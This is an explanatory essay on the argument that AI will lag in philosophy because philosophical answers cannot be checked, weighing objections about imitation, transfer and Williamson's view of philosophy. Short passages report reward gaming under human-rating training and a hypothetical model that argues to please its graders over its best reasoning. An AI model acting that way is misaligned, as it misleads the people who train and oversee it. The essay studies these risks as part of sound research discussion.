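# Objections to the argument that AI will lag in philosophy because its answers cannot be checked

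## What is the argument, and which of its steps can be denied?

The verifiable-feedback asymmetry argument comes from AI safety, the field that studies how advanced AI could do serious harm and how to prevent it. According to the argument, AI systems will improve faster at engineering, mathematics and computer programming than at philosophy, because training works best with verifiable feedback. This is feedback from a quick and reliable way to check whether an answer is right, such as running a test or checking a proof. It is plentiful in programming and mathematics but almost absent in philosophy.

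The main defender of the argument is Wei Dai, a computer engineer with a background in cryptography who has written about philosophy and AI since at least 2010. When Forethought, a research organisation, interviewed him in June 2026, one question was whether the wisdom of the best AI systems must lag "dangerously behind" their skill in coding, mathematics and science. Dai has made his case piecemeal, over many essays and forum comments. In order, the steps are these:

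1. Training improves an AI model most where someone can check its answers cheaply and reliably.
2. Engineering, mathematics and code allow such checks. Philosophy does not.
3. Nothing else fills the gap: not imitation of human philosophers, not transfer (improvement on one kind of task caused by training on another), not human judgement.
4. So philosophical competence lags behind technical competence.
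5. The lag falls in a period of irreversible decisions, so it is dangerous.

Premise 4 follows from the first three, so anyone who rejects it has to dispute at least one of them. A critic can also accept that AI will lag in philosophy and dispute only premise 5.

### How training uses checks

Developers first train a language model on a very large body of mostly human text, a stage called pretraining. At each point the model predicts the next word, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal parameters so that the prediction fits the actual next word a little better. Pretraining does not reward truth, so the model is trained to predict a crank's writing in the same way as Hume's.

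Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards comes later. The model produces many attempts at a problem, a program checks each final answer, and the algorithm makes whatever led to the correct answers more probable. Nobody has to show the model how to solve the problem, as long as the program can identify a correct answer. *The best model for philosophy and conceptual research*, an undated blog post, credits this kind of training with the recent gains in mathematics and code. It adds that developers cannot simply include philosophy, because there is little or nothing to grade answers against easily.

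Developers also train models on human ratings, usually through a second model that learns to predict what people will prefer. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy harshly criticised this method in August 2024, in a passage that Willison (2024) quoted. He said that a model trained this way for long learns to game the reward, and he asked how anyone could give an objective reward for summarising an article or telling a joke. His criticism may be dated, but the same question applies to philosophy. He also listed rewriting Java code in Python as a hard case, so some programming tasks are difficult to check too.

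*Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, by another AI researcher, Jason Wei (not Wei Dai), contains the boldest statement of premise 1. His "law" is that the easier it is to verify answers to a task, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He names five conditions: everyone agrees on what a good solution is; checking one takes seconds; many checks can run at once; the check tracks real quality closely; and it can rank solutions as better or worse, not just pass or fail them. He therefore predicts a "jagged edge of intelligence", with AI much smarter at tasks that meet these conditions.

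As evidence, he observes that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has so far solved them. But he also remarks that a benchmark without easy verification would struggle to become popular. If hard-to-check tasks rarely become benchmarks, we can learn little from benchmarks about how AI does on them, which weakens his evidence. The mechanism behind the law supports it better, since an algorithm that learns from graded attempts learns more when the grades are plentiful and accurate.

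### A sorting function and Newcomb's problem

Suppose a model writes a function to sort a list of numbers in ascending order. A test program runs the function on ten thousand random lists and checks that no number in the output comes before a smaller one, and that the output contains exactly the numbers that went in, each as many times as before. A function that drops duplicates passes the first check but fails the second. The test finishes almost at once, and the share of lists sorted correctly gives partial credit, so all five of Jason Wei's conditions hold. Tests can miss a rare bug, but once somebody finds a list that triggers it, everyone will agree that it is a bug.

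Newcomb's problem is a puzzle in decision theory, the study of rational choice. You are offered two boxes. The clear one holds $1,000, and the opaque one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A very reliable predictor has already forecast your choice, and put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if it predicted that you would take that box alone.

Let *p* be the probability that the predictor is right. People who take one box win $1,000,000 × *p* on average, and people who take both win $1,000,000 × (1 − *p*) + $1,000. At *p* = 0.99, those averages are $990,000 and $11,000, and one-boxing has the higher average whenever *p* is above 0.5005. Two-boxers answer that nothing you do now can change what the predictor did earlier, so whether or not the money is in the opaque box, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking one.

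A test program for Newcomb's problem could simulate a million rounds and report the average winnings, but both sides already know the averages. In the comments under *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (2026), a forum post on the nature of philosophy, one reader describes meeting somebody who admitted that one-boxers end up richer and still argued for taking both boxes. Another replies that this is unsurprising, since the problem statement all but gives the averages. He suggests that a two-boxer might reason that the choice is not free so far as it is perfectly predictable, set that possibility aside, and use whatever freedom remains to take the extra thousand.

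A developer could reward a model for its dollar winnings in Newcomb's problem and would soon have a model that takes one box. But this would train the model towards one side's answer, because the two sides disagree about whether average winnings are the right score. The problem therefore fails the first of Jason Wei's conditions, that people agree on what counts as a good solution.

Newcomb's problem can also be a reason for optimism. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog points out in *Can AI do philosophy?* that nobody needs a physical experiment to work on it. Once there are very many capable AIs, he expects laboratory work to become a bottleneck for science but not for philosophy. That is a reason to expect fast progress if AI can do philosophy at all, though he says it does not show that AI will be good at it.

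### What sets philosophy apart

Some claims are easier to check than others, and much of science is hard to check. A new diet takes a minute to propose and years to test. In the January 2026 essay *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith, a philosopher at the AI company Anthropic who is writing for himself, says the same of forecasting and of arguments about the safety of new technology. In those fields, he says, the data eventually arrive, and in the meantime people can practise on shorter forecasts or on older ones. In philosophy, and above all in ethics, that kind of feedback never comes. Philosophers sometimes reach a consensus, but that doesn't establish that the consensus is right.

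Dai defines philosophy as the problems for which we lack workable, explicitly understood methods, so the difficulty is part of the definition. A field therefore leaves philosophy once people learn to study it systematically, as physics and logic did. Dai (2019), in *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, had already called philosophy "the opposite of math". A proof can end a mathematical dispute after perhaps a round or two of finding and fixing mistakes, but there may be no number of rounds that is sure to settle a philosophical one.

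Dai's definition mentions only methods for finding answers, which are different from checks on answers. A hard open problem in mathematics may have no known method of attack, but other mathematicians can verify a proof once somebody writes one. Newcomb's problem has neither a method nor a check. The asymmetry argument depends on philosophy lacking checks, and its conclusion would not follow from a lack of methods alone.

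*AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* (Dai, 2024) illustrates the argument, including both deficits, by comparing philosophy to drawing hands. Dai had been using the image generator Stable Diffusion, which at the time produced attractive landscapes but gave hands six fingers, and he wondered why it drew hands so badly. Hands take many poses, a flat picture hides part of them, and in most training images they are tiny and blurred. They also make up such a small share of the data that a model uses little of its capacity on them.

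Dai thought philosophy shares three of the handicaps AI had in drawing hands: good training examples are scarce, a lot of unhelpful material is labelled "philosophy", and philosophy makes up a small proportion of the data. But he was confident that hands were not a very hard problem in the long run (and AI-drawn hands did later get much better), because developers could always photograph more hands and had an explicit understanding of how a hand works, and because anyone can see at a glance that a hand is wrong. In his view, philosophy has none of these advantages, since there is no quick way to produce more good data, no good explicit understanding of the principles, and no easy way to recognise how well the work is going.

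A commenter asked Dai what he meant by "scarce". The training data might contain good philosophy that people can recognise but haven't yet sorted from the bad. Or people might be unable to tell good from bad reliably enough to sort it. Money can fix the first problem, but the second is the same as premise 2. Dai replied that he was unsure and gave some credence to each possibility.

### Why nothing else would fill the gap, and why the timing matters

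The argument depends heavily on premise 3, because a lack of checks would not produce a lag if models could learn philosophy some other way. Dai defends the premise's parts separately. On imitation, *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* divides philosophical reasoning into proposing ideas, evaluating them, and updating a hidden state of mind that changes how the philosopher does both from then on. He allows that a model might learn to approximate the evaluating, but he doubts that there are enough examples to teach it the proposing, and the hidden state is never written down.

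Dai is suspicious of transfer, the idea that the same AI methods would work equally well for science and philosophy, because the ways humans make progress in the two look so different on the surface. In a reply under Carlsmith's essay, he says human judgement is slow and expensive, and seems unsafe to rely on once a much more capable system is optimising to please the judge. He finds scalable oversight "underwhelming so far", at least from public reports. Scalable oversight refers to methods that help people, often with AI assistance, judge work they could not judge unaided.

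Dai offers these as grounds for doubt. When asked several sceptical questions under the essay on hands, he said that he was "pretty uncertain" about many of the answers, and that this left a lot of room for risk. He does not need premise 3 to be certain, because if the stakes in premise 5 are high enough, even a fair chance that nothing fills the gap is bad.

Two claims explain why a lag in philosophy would matter. Dai, in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019), holds that a good long-term future depends on getting many philosophical questions right, and that these are hard for us to answer. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that by speeding up research, AI could compress a century of technological progress into a few years, bringing "consequential and hard-to-reverse decisions, in rapid succession". Its examples include races to claim resources in space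 and the treatment of digital beings that may deserve moral consideration. The feared result is lock-in, a decision or state of affairs that later generations cannot reverse. Dai's scenarios of harm include value lock-in and AIs that persuade people with bad philosophical arguments.

### What it means to lag

"Philosophical competence" can mean knowing the literature, arguing in ways that experts rate highly, or reaching right answers. A model that can explain both positions on Newcomb's problem and say who holds them knows the literature. If it wrote one paper in favour of taking one box and another in favour of taking two, referees might admire both. But at most one paper would have the right conclusion, and we could not tell which from the referees' admiration.

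Some people doubt that every philosophical question has a right answer independent of us. Carlsmith leaves this open, especially for ethics, and aims for the kind of philosophy humans would endorse on reflection. By that standard, a right answer is one that people would accept after enough thought, and nobody can look that up either. He also distinguishes being able to do such philosophy (capability) from actually doing it (disposition), and the asymmetry argument is about capability.

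The asymmetry argument also concerns rates of improvement rather than current ability. Bentham's Bulldog judges that current models answer philosophical questions better than most undergraduates and worse than doctoral students. This is one reader's impression, mostly of how well the models argue. Even if it is accurate, the argument could still be sound, because a model might get steadily better at philosophy but fall further behind its own ability in mathematics every year.

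AI has improved quickly at mathematics. The research institute Epoch AI maintains FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. When its hardest part, Tier 4, launched in July 2025, the best AI score was about 5%, and scores have risen a great deal since then.

For philosophy in the sense of right answers, there is no such score, and it is hard to see how anyone could produce one, because the test would need an answer key. So in that sense premise 4 rests on inference from the earlier premises. In the other two senses, people can look for a lag directly by quizzing models on the literature or asking experts to mark essays the models write.

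### Where the critics object

Critics rarely dispute premise 1 and concentrate on premise 3. In a long comment on Dai's essay on hands, one reader asks why AIs would not become competent at philosophy by default, through transfer from the existing literature and human evaluation. Bentham's Bulldog argues that humans know many things they cannot verify, and suggests that each generation of AIs could grade a slightly better one. He also relays Carl Shulman's proposal to find out which ways of reasoning do best on checkable questions, then trust them on questions that cannot be checked.

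The philosopher Timothy Williamson's view of philosophy casts doubt on premise 2. He regards it as a science, with methods not starkly unlike those of other sciences. *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* explores what this would mean for AI, although its author thinks Dai is more likely to be right. Carlsmith doubts premise 5. He expects sufficiently advanced AIs to acquire the capability eventually, and he notes that seeing what is wrong with an AI that kills everyone doesn't require sophisticated philosophy.

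| Objection | Premise it denies |
|---|---|
| Models already take philosophical competence from human text | 3, on imitation |
| Gains in reasoning carry over from checkable fields to philosophy | 3, on transfer |
| Humans made progress in philosophy without checking | 3, in general: something other than checks can drive progress |
| Human or AI judges can stand in for checks | 3, on judgement |
| Philosophy is a science much like the others | 2, on the contrast between philosophy and checkable fields |
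| Any lag will be temporary | 5, on timing: the lag may close before the irreversible decisions |
| A lag would matter little for safety | 5, on danger |

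## Have models already learned to do philosophy from human writing?

In pretraining, a language model trains on Hume, Kant and many other writers without anyone first deciding which of them was right. So even if philosophy offers no verifiable feedback, a model might pick up philosophical skill from human writing, and then premise 3 would be wrong about imitation.

The objection is that models have already learned to do philosophy by the end of pretraining, because their training text contains a large amount of human philosophy. To predict that text well, a model has to represent how philosophers reason, since what a philosopher writes next depends on the argument so far. Later training then only has to bring out the skill.

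A passage might define knowledge as justified true belief and then describe a woman who looks at a clock showing three o'clock and concludes that it is three. She is right only by luck, because the clock stopped exactly twelve hours ago. The next sentence will probably say that she does not know the time, although her belief is true and justified, and the sentence after that may amend the definition. A model that predicts both sentences seems to need some grasp of how counterexamples work. But philosophers have retold this case so often that a model could have memorised it, so an unpublished counterexample would be a better test.

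There is good evidence that models learn a lot about particular writers. *What the End of Anonymous Writing Means for Academia* (Weinberg, 2026), on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, describes a preprint that tested whether models could identify who wrote a single text. The models had no web access, no list of candidates and no writing samples to compare. The best model, Claude Fable 5.2, correctly named the reviewer for 56% of private peer reviews. This fits the claim that prediction teaches a model much more than general fluency. It doesn't show that the model can reason like the people it recognises, since favourite phrases and topics may be enough to identify a reviewer.

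The reader who asked Dai why AI would not become competent at philosophy by default, from the existing literature and human evaluation, also asked him about housework. The question was whether robots will reliably clean any room, do the laundry and wash the dishes before an AI is as good at philosophy as the median Harvard graduate student. If ease of checking were all that mattered, the robots should come first by a wide margin, because anyone can see whether a plate is clean. But people have written a great deal of philosophy and recorded very little of how their hands move when they wash up. If the AI philosopher arrives first, the supply of human examples must matter a lot too.

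A commenter under the forum post on Williamson is more optimistic still. Dai and Williamson both treat philosophy as building general theories, but the commenter draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein, who thought its proper job was to clarify and criticise language. Language models are already good at clarifying and criticising writing, they get better at it as developers scale them up, and AI companies have strong reasons to keep improving this skill. So the commenter thinks the models may be quickly approaching the best humans at this kind of philosophy.

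On Wittgenstein's view, philosophy has some feedback, since a person can report that a confusion has gone away. But people can feel clear about a question and still be wrong about it. Some of the questions behind premise 5 also require a decision, however well we understand the words. For example, somebody will have to decide how to treat digital beings, and a clearer use of the word "conscious" may not be enough to settle that.

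### What the tests measure

In July 2026 Bentham's Bulldog rated current models below doctoral students and above most undergraduates at philosophy. Others have tried to measure this skill, using various models and definitions of success.

In an early experiment, Eric Schwitzgebel and colleagues trained GPT-3 further on the writings of the philosopher Daniel Dennett to find out whether people could tell its text from his. *From Text to Discovery* (2026), a review of how language models are changing research, reports that experts did better than chance at telling AI text from a philosopher's, but were less reliable than expected. The experiment measured resemblance to one philosopher, which is at most a rough guide to how well a model argues. The result is also dated, because GPT-3 is many generations old.

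*LLMs4All* (2025), a review covering many academic disciplines, cites a finding that laypeople rated GPT-4's ethical advice as highly trustworthy. The ratings don't measure philosophical competence in any of the three senses, since the raters were not experts and advice that sounds trustworthy can be wrong. They do matter for safety, because people may rely on a model's moral advice whether or not it is sound.

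*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) comes closer to the skill in question because it tests how well models judge philosophical arguments. It gives two reasons why a stronger model might be no better at this. Pretraining text presumably mixes good and bad conceptual reasoning, so the ability might be there but take effort to bring out. Safety training could also make a model worse at questioning widely accepted ideas, which philosophers often have to do.

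The ranking supported neither worry. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company (GPT-5 beat GPT-4.1, and Claude Opus 4 beat Claude Opus 3), and larger models did better than smaller ones of the same generation. Showing a model a few examples first could make it reason much more thoroughly, which prevented some of its failures but not others. This is roughly what one would expect if models had learned a skill in pretraining but needed prompting to use it.

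But we can't tell from the ranking where the skill came from. Companies changed both the pretraining and the later training between models, so the improvement could equally be transfer from mathematics and code. A ranking based on ratings also measures agreement with the raters, so at best it is evidence of the second sense of competence, arguing in ways that experts rate highly. And since it doesn't compare progress in philosophy with progress in mathematics, philosophy could still be falling further behind.

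*How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) introduces a benchmark that shows what an answer key in philosophy can contain. Its test set has 220 US court opinions. A law professor wrote fourteen questions on legal philosophy, and three law-trained annotators answered every question for every opinion, producing 9,240 labels. One task tests how well models understand legal philosophy, and another tests how well they apply it in legal reasoning.

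So experts can produce an answer key for some philosophical work. But this key contains expert readings of judges' views on the nature and sources of law, and doesn't show whether those views are correct. A model could score full marks without any view on which philosophy of law is right, just as a historian can describe a theology accurately without knowing whether God exists.

The standards that philosophers apply to AI may also change as they use it. *A Failure of Expectation Calibration* (Weinberg 2026) reports on a three-year study by Yibo Meng and three colleagues, who asked 16 philosophy scholars to assess anonymised philosophical responses and interviewed them about AI. As the scholars became more familiar with AI, they gave it more credit for formal competence but narrowed what they counted as genuinely philosophical thinking.

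They may have changed their standards to keep machines out, or they may have learned over time what fluent answers were missing, as a teacher learns to recognise a student who has only memorised the right phrases. Either could produce the pattern that Meng's team found, and a sample of 16 is small.

### AI-written papers

In July 2026 the journal *Philosophy & Public Affairs* published an article that Anthropic's model Claude had mostly written. Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, submitted it. In *Philosophy Journal Publishes Largely AI-Authored Article*, on Daily Nous, Goldstein compares his role to that of a heavy-handed supervisor writing with a doctoral student. He supplied the thesis, narrowed the topic, developed some of the arguments, edited some of the prose, corrected errors and approved the drafts.

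The case is weaker evidence than it first seems. Svensson (2026) points out in *Borde filosofer använda mer AI?* ("Should philosophers use AI more?") that the journal knew an AI had written the text, so this was not a blind test. A human, not Claude, also proposed the central idea, so the case doesn't settle Dai's main doubt about imitation, which is whether a model can learn to propose philosophical ideas. A human also caught mistakes.

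The paper does show that a 2026 model under close supervision can produce much of the argument and most of the prose of an article that a leading journal will publish. A model with no philosophical skill could hardly have done this, however much the supervisor intervened. The journal has since banned AI-authored content, according to Daily Nous' *After Experiment, Journal Decides to Prohibit AI-Authored Content*.

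With less supervision, the results are worse. In *AI for Philosophy*, Strohmaier (2026) expects AI to drive a significant part of philosophical research, but he grants that simply asking a model for a paper tends to produce something underwhelming, or to require so much guidance that one may wonder whether the model was worth using. He finds that models dwell on minor technical points and struggle to produce truly new insights. Weinberg (2026) reports in *Coordinating the Philosophy Profession's Response to the Use of AI in Research* that AI-generated submissions have flooded some journals. The number of submissions is evidence of little beyond how easy such papers are to produce.

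Strohmaier also says that there is no well-documented case of an AI solving a philosophical problem, whereas AI has disproved a long-standing conjecture in geometry. This contrast fits the asymmetry argument, but it might look much the same if AI did not lag in philosophy. Mathematicians can check a model's disproof and announce the result, but philosophers seldom agree that even a human has solved a problem. If a model wrote down the correct solution to Newcomb's problem, many readers would say that it had made a familiar mistake.

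A contest may soon provide better evidence of what models can do with some human help. *AI Philosophy Competition* invited original, mainly AI-generated essays on any philosophical topic, each with a report on how the entrant produced it. The judges include philosophers such as David Chalmers and Hilary Greaves. The deadline was 31 October 2026, and the organisers promised results for the end of January. Even a brilliant winning essay would be evidence only of how highly experts rate its arguments. There are also no human-written essays to compare the entries with, and some of the credit will belong to the people who guided the models and chose which essays to submit.

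### What a model can't get by copying

Dai's complaint that good philosophy makes up only a small part of the training text is perhaps the easiest for a developer to address, because a company can pay philosophers to write more. Hindustan Times' *Why big AI labs are hiring so many philosophers* quotes Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, who calls philosophy lessons "a powerful mechanism" for improving a model's long chains of reasoning. Gabriel works for a company that sells such models, and the article gives no measurements to support him. Still, a few thousand careful examples could plausibly help a model tell good philosophy from bad.

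In his comment under Carlsmith's essay, Dai argues that much of human philosophy must be wrong because people disagree so much. Suppose philosophers divide evenly among four incompatible theories. At most one is true, so a model that copies the philosophers faithfully will give a false answer at least three times out of four. Training the model on more essays by the same philosophers would not change that fraction.

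A supporter of the objection can reply that a student whose teachers disagree still learns from them how to argue, and can reason well even if most of their conclusions were false. But Dai says that many *ways* of doing philosophy must be wrong too. This is true even within analytic philosophy, and more so across all the traditions on Earth. Developers would then have to impose their own tradition on everyone else, reproduce the full range of traditions, or find some compromise. Dai finds none of these options attractive.

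The student's case still has some force. People on opposite sides of Newcomb's problem mostly agree on what makes an argument valid, and they can often agree that a particular argument is bad. A model can learn this from both sides, but it can't learn which side to take by copying them.

Models may not even reproduce the disagreement accurately. PulseAugur's *AI models show artificial consensus, collapsing philosophical heterogeneity*, a brief news summary, describes a study in which language models stood in for human judges of philosophical questions. The models linked philosophical positions too strongly, partly because they treated specialists as all holding the same view. If the summary is accurate, the models understate how much philosophers disagree.

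A perfect predictor of human writing would reproduce philosophy's errors along with its insights. The reader of Dai's essay on hands asked him whether the problem was that AI would struggle to match the best human philosophers, or that avoiding a catastrophe would take something better than them. Bentham's Bulldog thinks that even without new kinds of ability, future models will somewhat exceed the best humans at tasks like finding objections and stating claims precisely. But he adds that we would probably still lose most of the value the future could hold, because philosophers are very far from converging on the hard questions and these models probably would be too.

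A model could go beyond any one philosopher by covering more fields and more theories. A question in metaphysics may depend on points in semantics, epistemology or physics, as Strohmaier observes, and few people can follow all of them. AI agents could translate thousands of published theories into formal language and search for counterexamples. In *filosoofia automatiseerimisest* ("on the automation of philosophy"), Laas reports a similar view from Louis Vervoort, who thinks models already map existing positions very well and will do more and more of the work of building consistent theories. Laas himself wonders whether they could produce anything that doesn't follow from their training data, such as a new school of philosophy.

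Strohmaier expects the most from AI in decision theory, axiomatic metaphysics and formal epistemology, where verification is easier. He also thinks the view that models get their abilities only from pretraining is out of date, since developers now train them in many other ways. Both points make it less likely that AI philosophy will stall at the human level. But they also imply that its progress would depend less on pretraining and more on training that requires checks.

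The pretraining objection could therefore be right about current models without refuting premise 4. If AI reaches the human level in philosophy by imitation but goes far past it in mathematics with the help of checked answers, it will lag in philosophy as Dai predicts.

He also worries that an AI may look philosophically competent before it has learned all the important parts of human philosophy, and that people won't notice. Weinberg (2026), in *New: Oxford Studies in Philosophy of AI and Computing*, quotes the philosopher Seth Lazar as saying that AI systems can now "one-shot a superficially-plausible philosophy paper", meaning produce one from a single request. The reader of the essay on hands had suggested that we should easily notice if AIs were bad at philosophy. That may have been true of the early models, whose mistakes were obvious. Once the obvious mistakes are gone, a reader has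 to find the subtle ones, and on a question without an agreed answer she may not be able to tell them from positions she rejects.

### Does philosophy require feeling?

Some philosophers think that no amount of text could teach a model to do philosophy. In *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm among philosophers*, published on the blog Leiter Reports in August 2026, Dan Kaufman writes that beauty, value, obligation and virtue all presume human feelings and perceptions, and that AI has none. He asks how AI could help a philosopher understand things that it cannot feel, see, hear or care about.

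If Kaufman is right, AI will be bad at much of philosophy for a reason unrelated to verifiable feedback. Dai would still be right that AI will lag in philosophy, but his explanation would be incomplete, and no improvement in checking answers would eliminate the lag.

Bentham's Bulldog considers a version of the same worry, that one may have to be conscious to understand consciousness, and that an AI that cannot feel pain may be unable to see what is bad about it. He answers that models trained on human data will probably pick up many human intuitions. Current models already describe pointless, intense pain as bad, and future ones might mirror the judgements of reflective people on such matters. If that isn't enough, he says, we should build conscious AIs and let them do the moral reflection.

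A model that mirrors human judgements should do well where people have already made them. A colour-blind person can learn from others that ripe tomatoes are red and unripe ones green, but he will have trouble judging the colour of a fruit that nobody has described to him. A model without feelings would have similar trouble judging a new kind of mind whose pains, if it has any, are unlike ours. But humans wouldn't have felt those pains either, so it is unclear how much our feelings would help us.

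Laas has a subtler reason to care about the author's experience. Epicurus was a human being much like the reader, and he drew on his own life when he wrote that pleasure is the purpose of life, which gives some hope that his advice will work for the reader too. ChatGPT can write the same sentence, but only by continuing patterns from its training data. Those patterns still come from people, many of whom also wrote from experience. A model's advice is therefore something like second-hand testimony, which is worth less than the original but still worth something, particularly if it comes from thousands of people.

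Much philosophy also seems to need little feeling. Kaufman's readers pointed to logic and parts of metaphysics, where philosophers prove things. One reader, A. B. Jimenez-Cordero, argued that even when philosophers never settle a question, they build up knowledge of which arguments fail and why. He expects AI to become very good at this work because it is mostly trying one objection after another. But he concedes that AI may be unable to do philosophy for us if philosophy is by nature an expression of the human condition.

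A mathematician who works in AI gave the thread a different reason for doubt, the asymmetry argument. Current models are much better at code and mathematics than at philosophy, the mathematician wrote, because a program can grade the first two automatically. The mathematician, who says they are neither a philosopher nor an AI enthusiast, could think of no way to make the same training work for philosophy, but was reluctant to rule it out after seeing models do so many supposedly impossible things.

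### Capability and disposition

Even if a model has learned how to do philosophy well, it may not do so when asked. Carlsmith regards this as the main challenge. He worries less about capability, since an AI that is better than humans at everything will also be better at philosophy. A superintelligence facing a hard case about manipulation would be able to know how humans would extend their ethics to it, but whether it would act on that knowledge depends on its disposition.

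He treats disposition as a problem of elicitation, which means getting a model to use a skill it already has. Checks make elicitation fairly easy in programming. A model can write both working and broken code because pretraining includes both, and developers can make it write working code more often by running tests and rewarding the programs that pass.

Suppose a model can write two essays on whether a certain sales technique is manipulative. In one, it follows its best reasoning to an unwelcome conclusion. In the other, it argues more smoothly for what the graders already believe. If the graders prefer the smoother essay, training strengthens whatever produced it, the better reasoning goes unused, and no test would reveal the mistake. So even if a model learns to do philosophy in pretraining, the lack of checks can still keep later training from bringing that skill out.

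Carlsmith tentatively suggests that philosophy may be harder to elicit than other work that is difficult to check. There may be one natural way to reason about whether a new machine is safe that any intelligent species would eventually find. A model could learn it from other tasks, or aim for it because it is the obvious target. But the way humans do ethics may be peculiar to humans, and teaching it may be more like raising someone in a culture than teaching a science.

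But human writing is an excellent record of human culture. If the aim is philosophy that humans would endorse on reflection, their writing is direct evidence of what they would endorse. It is much poorer evidence on questions whose answers don't depend on us, such as whether God exists. The pretraining objection is therefore strongest if Carlsmith is right to leave open whether ethics has answers independent of us.

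Human writing doesn't cover some of his examples. He thinks philosophy is largely a way of extending our concepts to unfamiliar cases. People have written plenty about manipulation by salesmen, parents and politicians, but a superintelligence might have to decide whether an exchange involving a million bots and a very complex data structure is manipulative, when no human could follow an explanation of it. The AI could not always ask people, because it might foresee that two phrasings of the question would get opposite answers, and choosing between them might itself be manipulative.

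To improve how models do philosophy, Carlsmith would collect high-quality examples of philosophical reasoning in practice, where someone has to decide how a principle applies to a real case. He thinks these would be more useful than the broad theoretical arguments of most academic papers, which suggests that the existing literature is not ideal training material. He would also let models reflect on their ethical views in a contained setting to see what they conclude. Finally, he would use tools that show how a model reasons, so that researchers could evaluate the process as well as the answer.

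Dai replied that it was "far from clear" that existing or foreseeable tools could make up for slow, expensive feedback and the lack of trustworthy grounding. Inspecting a model's reasoning could help with the two essays on sales techniques, because it might show that the model was writing to please the graders. It would help less if a model argued sincerely and carefully for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because researchers could follow every step and still disagree about whether the model was right.

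## Does training on checkable problems improve reasoning that cannot be checked?

A model that has learned all it can from human philosophers may still get better at philosophy through its training in mathematics and code. Practising on thousands of proofs may teach it to notice when a step depends on an unproven claim. The same skill should help it find the weak premise in an argument about free will. If enough skills transfer in this way, models do not need verifiable feedback on philosophy itself, and premise 3 is false.

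One argument for expecting transfer is that an AI that outdid humans across all of science and engineering would need a general ability to reason. It could hardly rely on a collection of narrow tricks, because new problems in those fields rarely come with an indication of which trick to use. It could then apply its general ability to ethics too, much as humans do philosophy with brains that evolved for other purposes.

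But a general ability to reason can be stronger in some fields than in others. A brilliant chemist may reason well about politics, but she reasons better about chemistry, because she has spent decades correcting her mistakes there after failed experiments. An AI with a general ability to reason would likewise have some skill in philosophy and might have far more in chemistry.

Someone could avoid this reply by defining "superintelligence" as an AI that beats humans at everything, including philosophy. Dai could still answer that the dangerous period comes earlier, when AI is already transforming technology but is not yet superintelligent in that sense.

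Timothy Williamson's account of philosophy offers another reason for the same hope. If philosophy is a science much like the others, AI that can automate the other sciences should be able to automate philosophy.

### Is philosophy a science like any other?

In an exchange in The Philosopher with readers of his book *Doing Philosophy*, Williamson argues that mathematics is a science but not a natural science, and suggests that philosophy is too. He is answering the common view that only experiment can discover anything about reality, which would leave philosophers just tidying up other people's concepts. He replies that mathematicians don't depend on experiments either, and that mathematics is more reliable than any natural science. Its proofs rest on first principles that nobody has proved, which are justified because they unify the mathematics people already had. He thinks this makes the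 laws of mathematics less different from the laws of physics than one might expect.

*Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* attributes to Williamson the stronger claim that philosophy differs from the other sciences no more than they differ from each other. Theoretical physics might be closer to analytic philosophy than to experimental physics. The post concludes that an AI that can carry out the methods of science should also be able to carry out those of philosophy, since the two overlap so much. It also concludes that if philosophy advances through small contributions from thousands of researchers rather than through rare visionaries, many copies of an AI could work on different parts of a problem at once.

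Dai replied with a challenge to name philosophy's counterpart to Solomonoff induction, an ideal rule for learning from evidence. The rule uses every computer program that could have produced the observations so far to predict the next one, giving more weight to shorter programs. No computer could carry it out in full, but it is a precise description of what a perfect scientist might do.

Dai adds that mathematics has logic and set theory. He grants that these formal theories are very far from perfect, but says philosophy has nothing remotely like them. He thinks this is because we understand the nature of science and mathematics much better than that of philosophy. He thinks this understanding also helps us make faster progress in those fields and build AI that is good at them. He asks why, if philosophy is just another science, we understand it so much less.

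This is a good question for Williamson, but it is a weaker objection to the claim that AI will be good at philosophy. Physicists made progress for centuries before Ray Solomonoff proposed his rule in the 1960s, and AI companies don't use it to train models either. They use programs that check answers, so the lack of a formal theory of philosophy may matter much less than the lack of checks.

Developers did not need a theory of consciousness to build models that can write proofs. That counts against the argument of another commenter, who went further than Dai and claimed that nobody can automate philosophy without first understanding thinking, and therefore consciousness.

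A reader of a 2025 version of the post thought the label "science" did not matter, since most of Williamson's claims would sound just as plausible with "religion" in place of "philosophy". The reader cared instead about whether the world corrects mistakes. AIs that decided quantum mechanics was fake, or that 2 + 2 = 5, would not achieve much. But if they decided they had a moral duty to spread some absurd creed, only humans could stop them, and humans might no longer have the power.

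Williamson could reply that people also suffer for some of their moral mistakes. He tells one of his readers that wrong answers about how to live could wreck your life or the lives of others. But lives go wrong for many reasons, so a wrecked life is ambiguous evidence against the philosophy behind it, and that evidence comes slowly. And someone whose false moral view mainly harms other people may do very well.

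Williamson admits that philosophers disagree far more than mathematicians do. This need not stop philosophy from being a science, but it makes a great difference to training. A program can check a proof because mathematicians have already agreed on the first principles and the rules. Williamson thinks choosing first principles is the part of mathematics most like philosophy, and no program can grade that choice.

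Even the stronger claim would not rule out a lag, because the sciences differ greatly in how easily anyone can check an answer. Philosophy could be an ordinary science and still be among the slowest for AI to learn. Running thousands of copies of an AI would not solve this problem, since each copy would have to identify which of the others' results were sound enough to build on.

The post's author leaned towards Williamson in 2025 but by April 2026 thought, without much confidence, that Dai was more likely to be right. That seems reasonable. Williamson gives good reasons to think that philosophers and scientists reason in similar ways, which makes some transfer likely, but we can't tell from his account how much.

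### How much transfer would be enough?

A transfer ratio makes the question more precise:

transfer ratio = gain on tasks nobody can check ÷ gain on tasks that can be checked

Suppose an AI scores 40 points in both mathematics and philosophy, on directly comparable scales. (All the numbers here are invented.) Training on checked problems adds 10 points a year to its mathematics score. If the transfer ratio is 0.3, the same training adds 3 points a year to its philosophy score.

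| Year | Mathematics | Philosophy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| 2 | 60 | 46 | 14 |
| 4 | 80 | 52 | 28 |

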